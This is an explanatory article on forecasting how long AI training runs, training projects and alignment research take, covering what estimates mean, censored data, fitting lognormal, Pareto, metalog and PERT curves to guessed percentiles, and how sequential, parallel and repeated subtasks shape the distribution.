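# Forecasting how long AI training runs and alignment research projects take

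## What a duration forecast has to say

Duration forecasting means estimating, before a piece of work ends, how long it will take in total. AI developers need such forecasts for the computing jobs that train a model, the larger projects around those jobs, and research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most forecasts start with a guess. The methods for turning a guess into a range of likely durations come largely from software engineering and project management, where researchers have long compared estimates with outcomes.

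If a researcher says a project will take six weeks and it takes twenty, the overrun ratio (actual duration divided by estimated duration) is 3.3. Whether the forecast was bad depends on what she meant by "six weeks", and people seldom explain what their estimates mean.

### Four meanings of "six weeks"

Before the work starts, many durations are possible, and some are more likely than others. The mode is the single most likely duration, the median is the duration that half of all outcomes exceed, and the mean is the long-run average. Percentiles let a forecaster choose a level of safety. For example, 90% of cases take no longer than the P90. A careful person commits to a duration near a high percentile.

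The mode, median and mean of a duration forecast rarely coincide, because early and late finishes rarely balance. Work cannot take less than zero time, but it has no upper limit, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) gives the example of a thousand drives from home to the office, with a mode of 30 minutes, a median of about 37, a mean of about 40, a P90 of 55 and a P99 of about 70. A driver who allows the "most likely" 30 minutes arrives on time on only about 30% of drives.

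The usual curve for such data is the lognormal distribution, that of a positive quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Its width depends on one number, sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the logarithm. If six weeks was the researcher's median and twenty weeks her P90, σ comes to 0.94 and the mean to 9.3 weeks. Now keep that σ and change only the meaning of "six weeks":

| What "six weeks" meant | Implied median | Chance of passing six weeks | Chance of passing twenty weeks |
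| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely duration (mode) | 14.5 weeks | 83% | 37% |
| Median | 6 weeks | 50% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.9 weeks | 32% | 4% |
| Commitment at the P90 | 1.8 weeks | 10% | 0.5% |

Twenty weeks is an unremarkable result if the forecaster gave the most likely duration (the mode), but a result that long had a one-in-two-hundred chance if the forecaster gave the P90.

In practice, people mean different things by an estimate. Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, paid 423 developers at fourteen companies in Romania, Ukraine and Poland to estimate four programming tasks, then asked them what their numbers had meant. For 37%, the estimate assumed no major problems, or almost none. Another 27% had given the most likely effort, 9% a figure they were unlikely to exceed, and 5% a median. The remaining 22% could not say exactly what they had meant or chose none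 of the descriptions offered. Developers within the same company disagreed about as much as developers across companies. Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers the same question. Estimates can still fall in the middle of the outcomes even if whoever gave them did not intend a median, so a forecaster has to check against records whether they do.

An overrun can look like an underrun when people use "estimate" to mean different things. In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold followed 32 projects at a Norwegian software company and asked for the most likely effort in each. Six of the estimates were for the most likely effort, and those projects overran by 11% on average. Seventeen were closer to a plan or a price agreed with the customer, typically with a safety buffer, and those projects took 8% less effort than estimated. Once the researchers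 removed the stated buffers, the seventeen also overran by about 10%.

The right number to ask for depends on its use. A scheduler deciding when the next job can start does well with the median, which gives the smallest average absolute error. A budget holder who pays for many projects needs means, because adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, while adding means does give its mean. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, shows this with three tasks, each lognormal with a median of one week and a σ of 1. Their total has a median of about four weeks, rather than the three weeks found by adding the medians, and a mean of 4.95 weeks. If the budget covers only one project, a high percentile is safer. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen mention the P50 for planning and the P85 for budgeting, and the researcher's P85 is about sixteen weeks.

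Someone with a deadline needs to know the probability of finishing by that date. In *How to think about task estimation*, the software developer drmaciver distinguishes cost from deadline with the example of someone who flips a coin today and once each day after that until it lands heads. The average delay is one day, but there is a one in eight chance of getting three tails in a row and missing a deadline two days away. Being 99% confident of getting heads requires allowing for seven flips.

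### Time, tails and unfinished work

A forecaster has to specify whether a duration is working time, the hours that people or machines spend on a job, or calendar time, the days from start to completion. A job of 120 working hours takes six calendar weeks at 20 hours a week and twenty at six hours a week, so a job that takes twenty weeks instead of six may not have overrun its estimate of working hours. Much of the research on estimation uses working hours, whereas release dates and grant periods are set in calendar time, which also includes waiting for chips, reviewers or colleagues.

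The hazard rate is the chance of finishing in the next moment if the work is still unfinished. The coin's hazard rate is constant, because each flip has a one-half chance of ending the job however many tails came before. The hazard rate of the researcher's lognormal peaks in the early weeks and then declines. If the project is unfinished after six weeks, it has a 13% chance of ending in the seventh, but if it is unfinished after twenty, it has a 9% chance of ending in the twenty-first.

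A falling hazard goes with a heavy tail, in which the chance of very long durations shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The lognormal has such a tail. A power-law or Pareto tail is heavier again: the chance of exceeding *t* falls as *t* to the power −α, where α is the tail exponent. With α at 1.34, doubling the duration cuts the chance of exceeding it only to about 40% of what it was. All three of the following curves have a median of six weeks and a P90 of twenty, to within a day:

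| Shape | Chance of passing 60 weeks | Expected total if unfinished at week 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 0.1% | 29 weeks |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.94 | 0.7% | 34 weeks |
| Power law from week six on, α = 1.34 | 2.3% | 79 weeks |

The last figure comes from a formula in the discussion of Cook, in *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*. Under a power law, work still unfinished at time *t*₀ has an expected total duration of α*t*₀/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and an infinite one otherwise. So a planner who supplies only a median and a P90 has not specified the tail of the distribution, which is the part of the forecast that matters most once a project is late. To specify it, the planner needs past data or an argument about how the work is put together.

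Past data have a gap in the tail of long durations because some cases are censored. A censored case is a project that was unfinished or abandoned when someone collected the data, so only a lower bound on its duration is known. Suppose a team finishes four projects in four, five, six and nine weeks and gives up on a fifth after twelve. The finished projects average six weeks. Including the fifth at its lower bound raises the average to 7.2 weeks, and the true figure could be far higher. Long projects have more time to be cancelled, so a table of completed work will tend to make the tail look thinner than it is.

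A reference class is a set of past projects similar enough to a new one to provide a base rate for it. The thousand drives are a reference class for tomorrow's drive. If a research group's last nine papers took between eight and thirty weeks, with a median of fourteen, then fourteen weeks is a sensible starting point for the tenth, even if its first author feels sure it will take six. It is hard to decide which past projects are similar enough, especially in alignment research, where there are few to choose from.

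### Four kinds of work and their finish lines

Every definition so far assumes that someone can say when the work was finished. That assumption is safer for some kinds of work than for others.

A short task, such as fixing a bug or writing a script to clean a dataset, takes one person hours or days. It ends when a test passes or when whoever asked for it accepts the result. This endpoint is somewhat flexible because people can lower quality to save time, and on larger software jobs that can hide a whole delay. Grimstad and colleagues describe a project of about forty people with a fixed launch date, in which changes to one system ran two weeks late. The team tested less and delivered on the day, so a later comparison of dates would have shown no schedule overrun. Scope can also change. At the Norwegian company, one project's 50% overrun shrank to 10% after the researchers allowed for functionality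 that nobody had originally asked for.

A training run, one continuous job that trains a model on a cluster of chips, has a much clearer end point. The developer sets a number of updates to the model, and the job stops when it reaches that number. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) lists four runs of 200 updates each, on the same six chips, which took 19.6, 22.4, 23.2 and 23.6 hours. The σ of those four figures is about 0.08, less than a tenth of the researcher's. These are measured durations of successful jobs on small models, with no forecasts to compare them with, so they are little help in predicting how a months-long run on thousands of chips might go wrong. Developers also partly choose how long a large run lasts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates from 38 large language models that training time at the frontier has grown by about 1.4 times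 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better hardware and algorithms.

A training project covers all the work from the plan for a model to its release: data, test runs, the training runs themselves, evaluation and any halts. Release is a public event, but the developer decides when it happens and can bring it forward by dropping part of the plan. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small example, in which researchers trained successive generations of a 27-billion-parameter model on a cluster leased for a fixed period. As the end of the lease approached, they gave each practice task three or four attempts instead of the planned eight, trained two of four planned variants, and skipped a third generation that could not have finished in time. The project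 kept to its schedule but did less work than planned, so its start and end dates alone would make the forecast look excellent.

Research splits into two kinds, bounded projects and open-ended problems, which need separate treatment. A bounded project has a deliverable, such as a paper or a tool. It could count as complete at the first full draft, submission, acceptance or use by other people. These may be months apart, but a forecaster can pick one in advance and keep to it. An open-ended problem has no known route to an answer and may have no answer.

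OpenAI took on a problem of this second kind in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team and the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", superintelligence being AI much smarter than humans. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the target date as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI came close to defining a completion test, since solving the problem would include providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Such a test depends on other people's judgement, and a community can be convinced too early, split, or change its mind. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before this test was applied, and moved its remaining members into other research, as Fortune (2024) reported. The team's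 attempt is therefore a censored case at around ten months. The problem itself is still open, because OpenAI had always expected other teams to contribute, so any dataset needs separate entries for the attempt and the problem.

Even a forecaster with perfect information about the research would have to choose a definition of "solved". Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, counts it as solved when people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw on their main beneficial capabilities, and have avoided a scenario in which humans lose control. He treats this as a fairly modest standard. A stricter one requires the ability to scale safely up to the most powerful agents anyone could ever build. Another requires doing so while keeping pace with extremely incautious competitors, and a third requires permanent security against loss of control.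 Two observers using different standards could agree on every event and still date the solution decades apart. Under the permanent standard, it is hard to see how anyone could record a completion date, since humans might always lose control later.

### Can one curve serve for all four?

The essay *Task estimation* proposes the simplest candidate for a general rule. It claims that a skilled developer's knowledge of how long an unstarted task will take follows a lognormal distribution with σ fixed at 1 and a median equal to the developer's own estimate, so the estimate changes only the scale. Under that rule, a six-week estimate implies a mean of about ten weeks and a P90 of nearly twenty-two, which would make the opening case quite ordinary.

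The same rule gives odd results elsewhere. For a training run with a median of 23 hours, it implies that one run in ten will take more than 80 hours, and it would almost never produce four runs as close together as those above. For a research goal with a median of four years, it gives a mean of 6.6 years and a P90 of about 14 years. Like any lognormal, it also implies that the work is certain to finish eventually, which isn't guaranteed for an open-ended problem.

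One distribution, rescaled by the median guess, can describe short tasks, training runs, training projects and research only if guesses are close to the actual median in each kind of work and the spread around them is about the same. Some research problems may also never be solved, and no choice of σ can represent that share.

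## Fitting a distribution to a median and tail percentiles

To fit a distribution to guesses, a forecaster picks a family of curves and finds the curve in that family that matches them. Take the researcher who said six weeks and perhaps twenty, and suppose she meant calendar weeks, with six as her median and twenty as her P90. These numbers are illustrative. Once they are fixed, the choice of family determines the probabilities of durations she didn't mention.

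### A lognormal from two guesses

A normal distribution is a poor choice here. Its P90 lies 1.2816 standard deviations above its median, so her guesses imply a standard deviation of (20 − 6)/1.2816, or 10.9 weeks. That puts 29% of the probability on impossible negative durations. If her range were narrower, the choice between a normal and a lognormal would hardly matter. The blog essay *Making better estimates with scarce information* fits both distributions to the same 5th and 95th percentiles. When the 95th percentile is twice the 5th, their means differ by only 3.6%, but when the percentiles are 0.5 and 50, the normal has a mean of 25.25 and the lognormal 13.32.

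The lognormal rules out negative durations. Write *T* for the duration and *m* for its median, so that ln *T* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Taking logarithms leaves the order of outcomes unchanged, so the median of ln *T* is ln *m*, and its P90 is the logarithm of the P90 in weeks. Hence:

μ = ln *m*

σ = ln(P90/*m*) / 1.2816

For the researcher, μ is ln 6 = 1.79 and σ is 1.204/1.2816 = 0.94. Any other percentile equals *m* · exp(*z*σ), where *z* is the number of standard deviations at which a normal curve reaches that percentile. For the P99, *z* is 2.326, and the result is 6 × 8.9, or about 53 weeks. The mean is

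*m* · exp(σ²/2) = 6 × 1.555 = 9.3 weeks.

The mean exceeds the median because overrunning by some factor adds more weeks than finishing early by the same factor saves. Taking 3.3 times as long as the median adds 14 weeks, while finishing 3.3 times faster saves 4.2.

A planner with a different percentile replaces 1.2816 with the matching *z*: 0.674 for a P75, 1.036 for a P85, or 1.645 for a P95. Only the ratio of the two guesses affects σ. If the researcher doubled her guesses to twelve and forty weeks, σ would stay at 0.94 and every percentile would double. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) calls exp(μ) a scale parameter and σ a shape parameter.

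### A third guess

Now suppose she adds that she has a one in ten chance of finishing within four weeks. No lognormal can match all three guesses. A lognormal is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so its P10 must be below the median by the same ratio as its P90 is above it, which puts the P10 at 6²/20 = 1.8 weeks. The curve fitted to her median and P90 gives a 33% chance of finishing within four weeks.

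One repair is to add a minimum duration. In the three-parameter or shifted lognormal, which R Documentation's *Three-parameter lognormal distribution* defines, the logarithm of the time above a lower bound *s* is normal. The symmetry then applies to the time above *s*:

(P90 − *s*)/(*m* − *s*) = (*m* − *s*)/(P10 − *s*)

After cross-multiplication the *s*² terms cancel, leaving

*s* = (P10 · P90 − *m*²) / (P10 + P90 − 2*m*).

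Her guesses give a minimum of (80 − 36)/(24 − 12), or 3.67 weeks. Her P10, median and P90 are 0.33, 2.33 and 16.33 weeks above that minimum, each seven times the one before. So σ is ln 7/1.2816 = 1.52. The mean is 3.67 + 2.33 × exp(1.52²/2), or about 11 weeks, and the P99 is about 83 weeks.

The repair has odd side effects. The most likely duration becomes 3.9 weeks, which is shorter than her P10, because the curve puts a tenth of the probability in the two days or so after the minimum. The late tail also now depends heavily on her P10. A P10 of three weeks gives a P99 of 65 weeks, and a P10 of five gives 135. This link comes entirely from the assumed symmetry, since a lucky early finish isn't obviously that informative about disasters. If her P10 were below 1.8 weeks, the formula would give a negative minimum. A P10 of one week, for example, gives a 3% chance of a negative duration.

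*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) instead fits a shifted log-logistic curve to three expert percentiles, partly because its percentiles have an explicit formula. The logistic curve is also symmetric, so the minimum is again 3.67 weeks. Its tails are fatter than the normal curve's, so the mean doubles to 22 weeks and the P99 rises to 140 weeks.

The metalog is a more flexible family, which Thomas Keelin introduced in 2016 for fitting curves directly to percentiles. Its formula gives the value at each cumulative probability *y*, so *y* = 0.9 returns the P90. The three-term version, as set out by Khokhlov (2021), in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*, is

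*M*(*y*) = *a*₁ + *a*₂*L* + *a*₃(*y* − 0.5)*L*, where *L* = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)).

Each guess gives one linear equation, and the three equations determine the three coefficients. If she enters her guesses in weeks, *a*₁ is 6, *a*₂ is 3.64 and *a*₃ is 6.83. The curve matches all three guesses, but its P1 is 4.6 weeks, which is later than its P10 of four weeks. A higher percentile can't have a lower value, so the curve isn't a probability distribution. In *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form*, Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019) call such coefficients infeasible and advise checking for them every time.

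Fitting the logarithms of the guesses solves the problem here and also keeps durations positive. The coefficients become

*a*₁ = ln *m* = 1.79

*a*₂ = ln(P90/P10) / (2 ln 9) = 0.37

*a*₃ = ln(P10 · P90/*m*²) / (0.8 ln 9) = 0.45

and the duration at probability *y* is exp(*M*(*y*)). The mean is about 12 weeks and the P99 about 90. This version has no hard minimum above zero, and it leaves a 1% chance of finishing within 3.1 weeks, which seems more believable than a total ban on anything under 3.67. Metalogs with more terms can follow almost any shape. Keelin and colleagues used nine terms and nine percentiles to produce curves that look identical to lognormals. But a planner rarely has nine percentiles, and extra terms add no knowledge of the tail.

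*Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* presents another family, which passes exactly through any P10, median and P90 within limits the user chooses. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, first fitted a metalog to each respondent's answers. Whenever a fit failed its checks, the survey tried the next option, which was the Johnson family for some respondents, then a mixture of three skewed bell curves, and finally a shifted lognormal.

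### PERT and the missing tail

Project managers have used three guesses since around 1960, in a method called PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The planner states an optimistic duration *a*, a most likely duration and a pessimistic duration *b*, and estimates the mean as

(*a* + 4 × most likely + *b*) / 6.

This formula is based on a beta distribution, which has a fixed minimum and maximum. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes the PERT curve as a constrained beta defined by those two limits and the mode.

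If the researcher enters 4, 6 and 20 weeks as her optimistic, most likely and pessimistic durations, the mean is eight weeks and the P99 is about fifteen. The chance of passing twenty weeks is zero, although she had put it at one in ten.

In PERT, *b* should be the worst case, not the P90, so the forecaster entered the wrong number. But correcting it requires her to know a maximum. If she chooses 53 weeks, the lognormal's P99, the PERT mean rises to 13.5 weeks, well above the lognormal's 9.3, even though PERT now rules out anything longer than 53 weeks. A hard maximum makes sense for a project on a cluster whose lease will expire, but it is hard to say what would set one for a research project. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* fits its curves numerically to the percentiles that experts report, which avoids mistaking a P90 for a maximum, although a fitted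 PERT curve still has a maximum.

### A power-law tail through the same points

A Pareto curve makes nearly the opposite assumption about the tail. Above a minimum *x*, the chance of exceeding *t* is (*x*/*t*)^α. Between the researcher's median and her P90 this chance falls by a factor of five, from 50% to 10%, while the duration grows by a factor of 20/6. So

α = ln 5 / ln(P90/*m*) = 1.609/1.204 = 1.34

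*x* = *m* / 2^(1/α) = 3.6 weeks.

The mean is α*x*/(α − 1), about 14 weeks, and the P99 is *x* · 100^(1/α), about 112 weeks, twice the lognormal's. Although this curve was fitted only to her median and P90, its P10 is 3.9 weeks, within a day of her third guess, so her answer about early finishes doesn't rule the curve out.

| Curve | P10 | Mean | P99 | P99.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal | 1.8 weeks | 9.3 weeks | 53 weeks | 109 weeks |
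| Shifted lognormal | 4 weeks | 11 weeks | 83 weeks | 258 weeks |
| Metalog on logarithms | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 90 weeks | 360 weeks |
| Pareto | 3.9 weeks | 14 weeks | 112 weeks | 627 weeks |
| Shifted log-logistic | 4 weeks | 22 weeks | 140 weeks | 1,062 weeks |

All five curves have a median of six weeks and a P90 of twenty weeks. The last four also match her P10 to within a day, but their P99.9 durations range from five to twenty years.

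Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, makes the same point with symmetric curves. He fits three distributions to an expert's median and quartiles, which match those of a standard normal. The three are a normal, a Student's t with five degrees of freedom, and a Cauchy, which has far heavier tails. Their P99s are 2.3, 3.1 and 21. Adding a P10 and a P90 would help if the expert could state them exactly, but Gosling finds that practically any symmetric curve with a single peak still fits once he allows for small errors in her answers.

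The Pareto distribution is better as a stress test than as a default. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) examined many datasets said to follow power laws and found that several could not reasonably do so. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) reports that most real data with a power-law shape have it only over a finite range. A curve fitted to two guessed percentiles can't show whether durations follow a power law, or over what range.

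Anyone who borrows an exponent from published work also has to check whether α describes the tail, as it does here, or the density (the height of the curve at each duration), which falls one power faster. *Anomalous Platelet Transport & Fat-Tailed Distributions* (2020) uses the tail exponent, while *Power-law distributions in empirical data* and *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* use the density exponent. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) warns of the ambiguity, then uses the density exponent.

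| | Tail exponent | Density exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researcher's Pareto | 1.34 | 2.34 |
| Mean is infinite | 1 or less | 2 or less |
| Variance is infinite | 2 or less | 3 or less |

A planner who mistook the density exponent of 2.34 for the tail exponent and kept the median at six weeks would estimate the chance of passing 60 weeks at 0.2% instead of 2.3%.

If a distribution has an infinite mean, you can still average a list of real durations, but the average never settles as the list grows, because sooner or later a new case is large enough to move it substantially. The researcher's Pareto has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects wouldn't settle either.

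### When σ is uncertain

A mean can also become infinite without assuming a power law. The lognormal fit treats σ as known, but the researcher might think some projects are more predictable than others, or have only a few past projects to estimate σ from. The researcher can represent this uncertainty by giving the variance σ² its own distribution, commonly the inverse gamma. Let *x* be ln(*T*/*m*) and *v* be σ², and let ∝ mean "is proportional to".

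1. For a known *v*, the density of *x* is normal: ∝ *v*^(−1/2) · exp(−*x*²/2*v*).
2. The inverse gamma density of *v* is ∝ *v*^(−ν/2 − 1) · exp(−ν*s*²/2*v*). Here *s* is a typical value of σ, and ν measures how firmly the forecaster knows it.
3. Multiplying the two and integrating over every possible *v* leaves a density for *x* that is ∝ (1 + *x*²/ν*s*²)^(−(ν + 1)/2).

The last expression is Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Its tails fall only as a power of *x*, whereas those of the normal fall as exp(−*x*²/2*v*).

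The mean duration is the average of *m* · exp(*x*) over this curve. The curve's tail shrinks only as a power of *x*, and the exponential grows faster than any power, so the mean is infinite for every finite ν, even with a thousand past projects. Averaging the lognormal mean, *m* · exp(σ²/2), over the possible values of σ gives the same result. The lognormal mean is about seven times the median at σ = 2, ninety times at σ = 3, and almost three thousand times at σ = 4. Under the inverse gamma, the probability of large σ doesn't fall fast enough to offset that growth.

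With ν at 5 and *s* at 0.82, the curve again has a median of six weeks and a P90 of twenty. Its P99 is 93 weeks, its P99.9 is 14 years, and its P99.99 is around 300 years. Bernhardsson fitted this model to a set of software tasks and got a P99.99 of 55 million times the estimate. He suggested that some tasks are essentially impossible, though he called this interpretation hand-wavy.

The median can be uncertain too. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) models financial losses as lognormal, with a special case of the inverse gamma for σ², and shows that μ then follows a shifted t. Some statisticians still use a lognormal for prediction. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* acknowledges that the exact predictive distribution for a normal quantity with unknown mean and variance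 is a t, but suggests that fitting its three parameters may be excessive. Using a lognormal does little harm to the researcher's median or P90, but it gives her a modest mean when the exact one is infinite.

Whether the mean is infinite depends on how the forecaster describes her uncertainty about σ, and two descriptions that look similar on a plot can give different results. The mean is finite if she is certain that σ is below some ceiling, however high, or if the chance of a large σ falls faster than exp(σ²/2) grows. A half-normal curve for σ with a scale of 2 meets neither condition. *Coarsened data in small area estimation* (2026), a study of smoking behaviour, addresses a similar problem with lognormal models by using a generalized half-normal curve with the same variance but a faster-falling tail, which guarantees that the required averages exist.

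### Stopping dates

A team would abandon a six-week project long before it had run for 300 years. If the team will stop after time *c*, the time it spends is the smaller of *c* and *T*, the time the project would take to finish. The mean time spent is the area under the curve of P(*T* > *t*) from *t* = 0 to *t* = *c*, so it cannot exceed *c*.

| Curve | Mean with no limit | Mean time spent, stopping at one year | Mean time spent, stopping at ten years | Unfinished at one year |
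| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lognormal | 9.3 weeks | 9.1 weeks | 9.3 weeks | 1.1% |
| Pareto | 14.2 weeks | 9.9 weeks | 12 weeks | 2.8% |
| Student's t on logarithms, ν = 5 | infinite | 9.3 weeks | 11 weeks | 2.3% |

With a one-year limit, the three means lie within a week of one another, so the choice of tail matters little to a manager who budgets for a single attempt and will actually stop it after a year. It still matters to someone who needs the answer however long it takes, because the limit leaves out the time that unfinished projects would need after the first year.

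A deadline has this effect only if work stops at the deadline. If the researcher misses a conference deadline and keeps working, *T* has the same distribution as before, and so the same mean.

A third operation, leaving out unfinished projects, is easy to perform by accident. If a group records only the projects that finish within a year, their average duration is 8.6 weeks under the lognormal, 8.7 under the Pareto and 8.3 under the Student's t. The Student's t now has the lowest average of the three, and the group could not tell from its records that the full distribution has an infinite mean.

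### When the P90 is really a P75

All of these fits assume that the researcher's stated P90 of twenty weeks is accurate. If twenty weeks is a lower percentile, *z* is smaller. The lognormal's σ is ln(20/6) divided by *z*, and its mean depends on the exponential of σ², so a small drop in *z* raises the mean substantially.

| What twenty weeks really was | σ | Mean | P99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
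| P95 | 0.73 | 7.8 weeks | 33 weeks |
| P90 | 0.94 | 9.3 weeks | 53 weeks |
| P85 | 1.16 | 12 weeks | 90 weeks |
| P80 | 1.43 | 17 weeks | 167 weeks |
| P75 | 1.79 | 30 weeks | 382 weeks |

If one project in four takes more than twenty weeks, rather than one in ten, the mean triples to about 30 weeks and the P99 exceeds seven years. Even with a one-year stopping date, the mean time spent rises from nine weeks to 14, and 11% of attempts end unfinished. For a team that will stop after a year, mistaking the P75 for the P90 therefore causes a larger budgeting error than choosing the wrong one of the three families in the previous table.

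Even a careful forecaster can't avoid this entirely. Gosling notes that facilitators often expect experts to judge probabilities only to the nearest 0.05. If the researcher's twenty weeks could lie anywhere between her P87.5 and her P92.5, the lognormal mean could be anywhere from 8.5 to 10.4 weeks.

He recommends showing experts what the fitted curve implies and asking whether they want to revise their answers. Under the plain lognormal, a third of projects finish within four weeks, a third take between four and nine, and a third take longer. The researcher would reject that immediately, since she gave only a one-in-ten chance of finishing within four weeks. To check her P90, the forecaster could show her the curve fitted with twenty weeks as the P75 and ask whether she believes one project in ten would run past 59 weeks.

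## How the arrangement of subtasks changes the forecast

A forecaster can ask the researcher what her six-week project consists of instead of asking her for another percentile. The project's task structure is the number of subtasks and whether they run in sequence, run in parallel, need repeated attempts or uncover further subtasks. This structure changes both the middle and the tail of the distribution.

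### Tasks in sequence

Bernhardsson's three tasks, each with a median of one week and a σ of 1, have a total median of 3.98 weeks and a mean of 4.95 weeks when they run one after another with no gaps. In his tables, each task has a P99 of 10.24 weeks, while the total has a P99 of 18.85 weeks, well under three times as much, because independent tasks rarely all run long at once. The total is therefore more predictable in relative terms than a single task, with a P99 that is 4.7 times its median, compared with about ten times for one task.

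One very uncertain task can undo this. If the three tasks keep their one-week medians but have σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2, the median total is still four weeks. The mean rises to 10.18 weeks, and the task with σ = 2 contributes 7.39 of them. That task's own P99 is 105 weeks and the whole project's is 108, so the other two tasks add little to it. Even in a list of seven tasks, one with σ = 2 accounts for nearly half the mean. A planner with an afternoon to improve her estimates should probably work on the task she understands least, even if it looks short.

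All these totals assume that the tasks are independent. At the other extreme, the tasks are perfectly correlated and all overrun by the same factor, perhaps because the same person estimated all of them too low. The total is then three times the duration of one task, with a median of three weeks and a P99 of about 31 weeks. The mean stays at 4.95 weeks, because means add whether or not tasks are correlated.

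For cases in between, *Approximating the sum of lognormal random variables* gives a formula, published by Lo in 2013, that replaces the sum with a single lognormal of the same mean. If the logarithms of the three durations have a pairwise correlation of ρ, that lognormal has

σ² = (1 + 2ρ)/3.

With ρ at 0.5, the median is about 3.5 weeks and the P99 is about 24 weeks. The formula is approximate, and for independent tasks it gives a P99 of 16 weeks instead of 18.85.

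*Asymptotics of sums of lognormal random variables with Gaussian copula* (Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa, 2008) proves that the far tail of a sum of lognormals is the same whatever the correlation between them, short of perfect correlation. *Asymptotics of log-normal random variables* (Tankov, 2013) explains that one term can exceed any threshold by itself, so the terms with the largest σ determine the tail. This doesn't contradict the effect of correlation described above, because the theorem applies further out than most planners look. When tasks are independent, the total exceeds 18.85 weeks 1% of the time, but the chance that any single task takes that long is only about 0.5%. About half of the cases beyond the P99 therefore come from combinations of moderately long tasks, and correlation changes how likely those combinations are.

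Engineering records suggest that deviations from planned durations cluster. Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides (2020), in *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks*, compared planned and actual durations of activities in 14 large projects. In 11 of them, an activity that deviated from its plan was more likely to follow others that had deviated, and across the projects the sizes of deviations were correlated up to four activities downstream. Santolini and colleagues interpret this as deviations spreading from one activity to the next, but a shared cause, such as one careless planner, could produce the same pattern. Their measure also counts early finishes as well as late ones, so it doesn't give the correlation between overruns, which a forecaster needs.

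### Tasks in parallel

If three people do the three tasks at the same time and all three must finish, the project ends with the slowest. The working time is still the sum, but the calendar time is the maximum. Each task has a one-half chance of finishing within a week, so for independent tasks the chance that all three do is 1/8. To find the median, write *F*(*t*) for the chance that one task has finished by time *t* and solve

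*F*(*t*)³ = 1/2.

*F* has to reach 0.794, which takes 2.3 weeks. With ten parallel tasks, the median is 4.5 weeks, and the chance of finishing within one week is about one in a thousand.

Correlation shortens the wait here, because perfectly correlated tasks of equal size all finish together.

| Arrangement of three tasks | Median | Mean | P99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In sequence, independent | 4.0 weeks | 4.9 weeks | 19 weeks |
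| In sequence, perfectly correlated | 3 weeks | 4.9 weeks | 31 weeks |
| In parallel, independent | 2.3 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 15 weeks |
| In parallel, perfectly correlated | 1 week | 1.6 weeks | 10 weeks |

If only one of the three has to finish, such as when three people try different routes to the same result, the median falls to 0.44 weeks and the P99 to 2.2 weeks. That gain disappears if the routes are perfectly correlated, for example because they all depend on the same false assumption.

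Project managers usually handle parallel work with the critical path, the sequence of activities from start to end with no slack. Adding up durations along that path underestimates the total, because some other path may turn out slower. The problem probably gets worse in large projects. In *Activity networks determine project performance*, Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022) examined 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 activities each. A schedule with ten times as many activities had a critical path only about 1.6 times as long, so most of its activities were not on that path. The share of activities on the critical path shrank faster than their model of how schedules grow allowed, which makes the measurement more convincing than the explanation. The researchers worked for a scheduling firm, which has an interest in showing that the critical path isn't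 enough.

In such a network, an activity delays its successor when it overruns by more than the slack between them. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed delays, a planner can calculate each activity's contribution to later delays separately. This is possible because a very long delay usually comes from one very long overrun, which is also the reason Tankov gives for sums.

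Computer clusters can handle slow parallel tasks by killing them and starting new copies. According to *Straggler Mitigation by Delayed Relaunch of Tasks* (2017), this can shorten a job considerably if task times have a heavy enough tail and the restart comes at the right moment. It works because the new copy's running time is a new draw from the distribution. If a research task is slow because the problem is hard, it will still be hard for the next person, so reassigning it is only partly a new draw.

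### Repeated attempts

Some work consists of trying the same thing until it succeeds. If each attempt has a known chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance of needing more than *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, an exponential tail. If *p* is one half, about one case in 500 needs more than nine attempts.

Now suppose the researcher doesn't know *p* and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She has to average over them:

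P(more than *n* attempts) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

Half of such projects still succeed at the first attempt. But one in ten needs more than nine attempts, and one in a hundred needs more than 99. The tail is a power law with exponent 1, and the mean number of attempts is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Every failure is evidence that *p* is low, so her chance of succeeding on the next attempt falls. After *n* failures, that chance is 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in eleven after nine failures.

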